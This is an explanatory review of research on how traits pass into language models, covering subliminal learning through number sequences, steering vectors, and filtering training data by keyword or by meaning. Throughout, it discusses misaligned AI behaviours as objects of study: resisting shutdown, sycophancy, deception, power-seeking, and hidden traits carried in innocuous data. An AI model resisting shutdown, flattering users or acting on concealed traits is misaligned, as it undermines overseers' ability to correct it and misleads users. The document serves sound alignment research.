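- **The same surrounding text.** One student had trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with opening instructions that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when the test used the same instructions, but in only 13 percent when the test used none. This dependence on exact wording is much what the phrasing account would predict, even though the trait itself has nothing to do with the words.

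Some explanations of how numbers could carry a preference concern individual tokens. According to the entanglement hypothesis, a model's vocabulary is so much larger than its internal state that the output vectors of unrelated tokens overlap, so raising the probability of "087" may also raise that of "owl". However, a later study found that the effect persists when the student trains only on numbers that aren't entangled with the animal. It traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When the researchers excluded these positions from training, the effect disappeared.

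*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that a "link" between a number and an animal can mean that their probabilities rise together, that their output vectors are similar, or that an internal state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

Part of the signal may be in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher wrote each number, then generated artificial sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern. These sequences produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. Most of the signal in the OLMo models must therefore be in something else, such as the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

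In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a model to love an animal works much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. When they removed this vector from the teacher, its number sequences no longer passed on the trait. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the trait. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector could not make the original model prefer the animal, and students didn't learn these preferences from numbers either.

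A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose that adding the owl vector to a model also raises the probability of "412" from 0.010 to 0.012. The teacher then writes "412" slightly too often, and thousands of other numbers shift in similar ways. The student can fit all these shifts at once by learning the owl vector, which also makes it prefer owls. In a different model, the owl vector would make other numbers more likely, so the same sequences would push the student in some other direction. This would explain why transfer is strongest within one model.

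If Blank and colleagues are right, the hidden-signal and persona accounts describe different parts of the same process, in which a signal hidden in the text strengthens the model's general representation of a trait. Other findings also suggest this. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often come to favour traits related to the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on numbers alone moved a student's representations of unrelated images closer to the teacher's trait.

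That shift was about the same size whether the teacher loved or hated the trait. But when asked for their favourite animal, students of owl-loving teachers named owls 9 percent of the time, and students of owl-hating teachers never did. The shift may therefore represent a concept, such as "owl", rather than a liking for it, and other parts of the signal may determine the attitude. A developer who found that a dataset strengthened a model's representation of flattery would not yet know whether it made the model more sycophantic or less.

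These results also complicate experiments that reword training text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated sentences, and filters removed any paraphrase that hinted at the animal. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases still strongly acquired two of the five preferences. The paper reports manual inspection of flagged samples but no human validation that the paraphrases were faithful, so it can't exclude subtle differences in meaning. Even so, if a sycophantic model rewrites conversations and a student trained on them is still sycophantic, the meaning of the conversations may not be the reason. Using a different model for the rewriting, and repeating the test with a paraphraser that lacks the trait, would make the result much easier to interpret.

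It is unclear how much of this applies to complex traits. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, Nature Asia reports. A model can show a preference for owls in one word, whereas sycophancy requires it to recognize what a user wants to hear and adjust its answer to match. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested whether traits last when each student becomes the teacher of the next. Where a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations. A developer who trains each model on the previous one's output would therefore need to know how the earlier models behaved, even if their text looks harmless.

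## Removing training data by keyword or by meaning

Developers routinely filter training data, and filtering can also test how a model acquires a trait. Removing documents by keyword should get rid of most of the trait if it comes from phrasings, but much of it should remain if it comes from a theme.

### Two kinds of filter and their errors

A keyword filter only searches for certain words or combinations of words, so it needs very little compute. A semantic filter uses a trained classifier or a language model to determine what a document is about, so it can identify "Leave me on, the computer pleaded" as a sentence about a shutdown.

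A filter that works by keyword or by meaning can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or keep a target document that it should have removed (a miss). Precision is the share of removed documents that were targets, and recall is the share of target documents that the filter removed.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 2,000 depict a machine resisting shutdown. The narrow list below contains phrases such as "shut down" and "switch off". The broad list adds words such as "robot" and "computer".

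| Filter | Correctly removed | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow keyword list | 1,200 | 18,800 | 800 | 6% | 60% |
| Broad keyword list | 1,960 | 88,040 | 40 | 2% | 98% |
| Classifier on every document | 1,800 | 4,200 | 200 | 30% | 90% |
| Broad list, then classifier | 1,764 | 3,236 | 236 | 35% | 88% |

The narrow list removes printer manuals and reports of factory closures. The broad list removes 9 percent of the corpus to catch harmful documents that make up 0.2 percent of it. Adding a classifier to the broad list keeps most of the harmless documents in the corpus, and the classifier has to score only the 90,000 documents the list flagged instead of all one million. But it can't catch the 40 harmful documents that the list missed.

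A developer who only wants the trait gone might prefer the broad list. The narrow list is more useful for finding out where the trait comes from, because it leaves 800 documents that depict the theme without the phrases. If the model still resists shutdown, the phrases were probably not the main source. The broad list removes almost everything that has either the phrases or the theme, so if the trait weakens, we can't tell which mattered.

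Real filters often make both errors. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers from the literature on pretraining filters, using web sentences that mention gender or region. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 49 percent of those about cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they would be much lower in ordinary text. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged content in a sample of 500 sentences, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

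All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a model trained to detect harmful text, put in its category for toxic and demeaning content.

A filter that uses a classifier may still respond to words rather than meaning. One of the two classifiers in the audit uses fastText, which relies mainly on the words and short phrases in a text and so resembles a weighted word list. The two classifiers also disagreed on sentences that mention Central America. One flagged 8.1 percent of them and the other 0.4 percent, while the list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3 percent.

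### Filtering out knowledge

The most thorough comparison of keyword filtering with a semantic filter concerns dangerous knowledge rather than a trait. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and kept 6,178 of the terms, such as "filoviruses". They flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents for the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent of those for a final stage with higher-quality text.

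In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a ModernBERT classifier to score the flagged documents. They set a very low threshold for removal, which still cut the share removed from the final stage to 4.96 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed 0.94 percent of the documents from the main stage, or about one in nine of those the list had flagged.

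Because the threshold was low, the classifier also made some obvious mistakes, such as removing an article about a basketball tournament that Covid had cut short and a question about how to disguise software code.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. The table compares filters applied to both stages of training. Random guessing scores 25 percent on the biology questions.

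| Filter | Biology questions, multiple choice | Biology questions, options not shown | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Both filters reduced the models' scores to chance on the questions without options. Adding the classifier made almost no difference to dangerous knowledge. It may have preserved slightly more general ability, but the two-point difference could easily be random variation, since each row is a single model. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on related scientific text.

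A word list can find nearly all the documents that state technical facts about viruses, because those facts come with rare technical terms, just as facts about people come with names. The classifier also scored only documents that the list had already flagged. The comparison therefore can't show what a model learns from documents that cover the subject without using the terms, so it doesn't establish that only words matter.

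O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering would work as well for traits. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without precise knowledge. They cite two studies in which researchers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

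### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document is imprecise if only one passage in it matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They targeted medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a small classifier to score each token using the text on both sides of it, so that, unlike a word list, it could treat "virus" differently in a text about influenza and one about computer security.

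The experiments used two ways of removing a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but does not learn to predict it. Full removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model cannot read it. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in the related subject of biology less than filtering documents did.

The advantage grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text after full removal only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. When the researchers randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold, so that the classifier removed more text, partly made up for a poor classifier but weakened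 the model's other abilities.

Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which are not necessarily the tokens that make a model better at medicine. The classifier could miss influential text on other subjects. Research on fact tracing found a similar difference between passages that state a fact and passages that make a model more likely to state it.

They expect their results to extend to filtering for misaligned behaviour, but they did not test this. In principle, a token filter could remove a courtier's flattery from a novel and keep the rest. If the filter used loss masking, the model would still have the flattery in its context while learning to predict the king's delighted reply. Misaligned behaviour would also be much harder to label than medical text. "Your poem is wonderful" is sycophantic only if the poem is bad, so the classifier would have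 to infer the poem's quality from the rest of the text.

### Filtering out stories about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on something much closer to a trait. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned with human wishes and one not. The situations involved deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. In one, the model must choose between building a successor loyal to its developers' goals and building one loyal to its own.

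The researchers used a hand-written list of 685 terms to remove documents about AI from one model's training data. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "LLM", were enough on their own to remove a document. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" in the same document as "kills" or "manipulates". The researchers aimed to catch all 230 labelled documents that showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while removing less than 10 percent of the data. The final list removed 9.30 percent of the main pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the data for a later stage called midtraining.

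For two other models, the researchers kept the original data and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. For each of 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety, language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation that chose either the aligned or the misaligned action. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

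The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All four models had the same post-training, which was fine-tuning on conversations followed by training on preferred replies.

| Change to the pretraining data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 39% |
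| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 19% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 10% |

Filtering clearly changed the answers, but position bias may explain part of the difference. The unfiltered model was the most prone to choose an option because of its position, which pulls its score towards 50 percent when researchers average over both orders. A model that picks at random also scores 50 percent. Each row again comes from a single training run.

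The filter was also too broad to show whether the model had learned from particular words or from a theme. It removed stories about rebellious machines, but also essays on AI risk, news about AI companies and much ordinary technical writing. "Machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were among its most frequent triggers. It would have removed both the stock phrases of defiant robots and most other writing on the theme. The researchers wanted to know whether writing about AI affects how models behave, and a broad list is a reasonable way to find out.

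We also can't conclude much from the misaligned choices that remained. They might come from documents on the theme that the list missed, or from stories about people. The researchers designed the list around the 230 labelled documents, so its success on those is weak evidence of its recall elsewhere. And filtering by AI keywords would probably leave in the story of the thirsty man and the snake, which was among the top ten documents for the shutdown reply in Grosse and colleagues' largest model.

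The two sets of synthetic documents describe the same kinds of situation, and the documents about aligned AIs often show the AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it, so the sets must share a lot of vocabulary. They had opposite effects because the AIs in them act differently. The documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 51 percent, while those about aligned AIs lowered it to 9 percent. A filter that removed documents mentioning deception or shutdown would delete both sets, and so would a classifier that recognized only the subject.

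A version of the phrasing account could still explain part of this. In the sample questions that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned option often begins with "Report" and ends with a clause such as "even though this might result in modifications". The same language model wrote the textbook questions, so they share this style. A model trained on thousands of documents in which AIs report problems to their operators might assign such options a higher probability because of their wording. Questions that word the aligned option unusually would help rule this out.

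Adding documents also had a larger effect than removing them. Adding the documents about aligned AIs to the filtered data worked only slightly better than adding them to unfiltered data, and the gap largely disappeared after post-training. This suggests that the filtered model lacked good examples, which filtering cannot provide.

Post-training also changed how the models ranked. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action about half as often as the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Timing must matter too, because adding the same kind of document only in the last stages of pretraining left models slightly worse than the unfiltered one. So a developer who removes every story about misaligned AI might make the pretrained model safer but not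 the finished assistant.

### Filtering fine-tuning data

Semantic filtering can be much more careful with fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough for a language model to read every example. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee used semantic filters to try to remove seven behaviours that a model showed after fine-tuning. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, refusing harmful requests, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

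They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had been through pretraining and midtraining, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples for each behaviour in four ways:

- A language model judged each example.
- A probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, scored how strongly each example resembled the behaviour.
- Another measure compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's activity on the example and on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
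- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence.

The methods were tested on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half of the mixture before retraining.

| Method | Harmful examples left, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
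| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 163 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe worked well here. But on the real fine-tuning data, using them to remove the top 10 or 25 percent of examples was usually no better than removing the same number at random, with refusal the one clear exception.

Only about 0.2 percent of the examples, roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the 50 were among those removed, so the result doesn't quite show what deleting the phrase would do.

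Researchers tested this for bold text by removing every bold marker from the training data. The retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers. If the model had learned to use bold from those markers, removing them all should have made it use bold much less.

They also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. It still tended to present both sides of an issue and to give politically liberal answers, although code has little to do with either. Bold text and comments that feelings are valid were less common than after training on the full mixture, and refusals did not increase. When the researchers added back the examples that the judge and the probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the model began to refuse.

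Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports much more success with preference data, which consists of pairs of replies with one marked as better. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. During this training, it became more likely to comply with them.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers first measured how the model's internal activity differed between a compliant reply and a refusal. They then used this difference as a probe to find pairs whose preferred and rejected replies differed in the same way. Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful replies by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs instead cut harmful replies by 78 percent. Rankings by a model judge and by the gradient method LESS were less effective with that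 many pairs, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

The pairs at the two ends of the ranking cover similar subjects. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the preferred reply complies. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the user asks for exaggerated insults about an annoying person, and the preferred reply refuses. Filtering by keyword or subject would therefore have deleted examples that teach refusal along with those that teach compliance.

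The researchers got the largest reduction, 84 percent, by dropping every pair from the four worst of the twenty language models that had generated the data, regardless of content. This result doesn't support the hidden-signal account, even though that account would also lead a developer to filter by source. The four models may have complied with more harmful requests, which anyone could see by reading their replies.

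### Why removing data often fails

The two fine-tuning studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Goodfire tried to change when a model refuses, and refusal was also the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could change by filtering. In both cases, the model had not behaved that way before the training stage they studied, so it must have learned to do so from the data that the researchers were filtering.

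For the other behaviours, the most likely explanation is that the model had already learned them. OLMo 3's midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning of any kind may then have only made the model act more consistently as an assistant, with all the habits it already associated with one. When Rosser and Lee took the model before any fine-tuning and made it begin its reasoning with "Okay,", its behaviour moved towards the fine-tuned model's, except on refusal. When they repeated the filtering for two behaviours on a version of the model without midtraining, it worked somewhat better, especially for comments about valid feelings. This fits the persona account, in which a model takes on an assistant's habits together.

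Some of the same results could occur if the behaviour had diffuse sources, with every example contributing a little. No ranking could then do much better than chance. When the researchers removed more and more of the examples that the judge had linked to presenting both sides, the behaviour declined about as fast as with random removal. The coding experiment is also consistent with diffuse sources, since even code would contribute. But diffuse sources do not explain why a different starting point makes filtering more effective.

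A filter with moderate recall will also make training examples seem unimportant if the ones it misses are enough to teach the trait. In the mixture with financial advice, random removal took out half of the harmful examples, but the model kept three-quarters of its misalignment. In the invented corpus, suppose that 500 documents are enough to teach resistance to shutdown in full. The trait would then survive unchanged after filtering with the narrow keyword list, which leaves 800 documents, but weaken after filtering with the classifier, which leaves 200. The difference between the two results would come partly from the number of documents left, not only from what those documents have in common.

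Poor ranking probably also played a part. The financial advice came from a different dataset than the harmless conversations, which made it easy to tell apart, so success there doesn't guarantee success on subtler behaviours. The model judge also had instructions to look for deference and uncritical agreement whatever the behaviour, which makes little sense for bold text. But poor ranking can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also tried removing the bold markers without any ranking, and that failed too.

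The fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the model learned sycophancy before fine-tuning, better filters for the fine-tuning data won't remove it, and the developer has to filter earlier data or add examples that teach something else. If many documents teach the same behavior, the filter has to catch nearly all of them. If the documents were ranked poorly, a better ranking method might be enough.

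### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have compared keyword and semantic filters that target a trait in a way that separates their effects. O'Brien and colleagues compared filters that target knowledge, but only on documents that contained the keywords. Tice and colleagues studied something close to a trait, but with a single broad keyword list.

A direct test would start by sorting the documents in a pretraining corpus into those that contain typical phrases of the trait, those that share its theme without the phrases, and the rest. For resistance to shutdown, the first group would include a notice that a club will "continue existing", and the second would include the computer that pleads to be left on. Researchers would then train five models:

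| Documents removed | What the model would show |
|---|---|
| None | How strong the trait is without filtering |
| Documents with the phrases, whatever their theme | How much depends on the phrases |
| Documents with the theme but not the phrases | How much depends on the theme alone |
| Both groups | Whether either group can make up for the loss of the other |
| Random documents of similar length and format | How much any loss of data matters |

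The second, third and fifth models should lose the same number of documents. The fourth model shows whether the two groups are redundant. If removing either group alone has no effect but removing both does, each group was enough to teach the trait. The test prompts should avoid the phrases, and the researchers should measure the trait both before and after post-training, since the models' ranking on the trait can change in between.

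Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models costs about $35,000, so five would cost about $175,000, and repeating each run to measure chance variation would multiply that. A cheaper version could add synthetic documents of each kind near the end of pretraining, where a small number had a large effect in their experiments. It would show how such documents can affect a model, but not how the documents already on the web have affected it.
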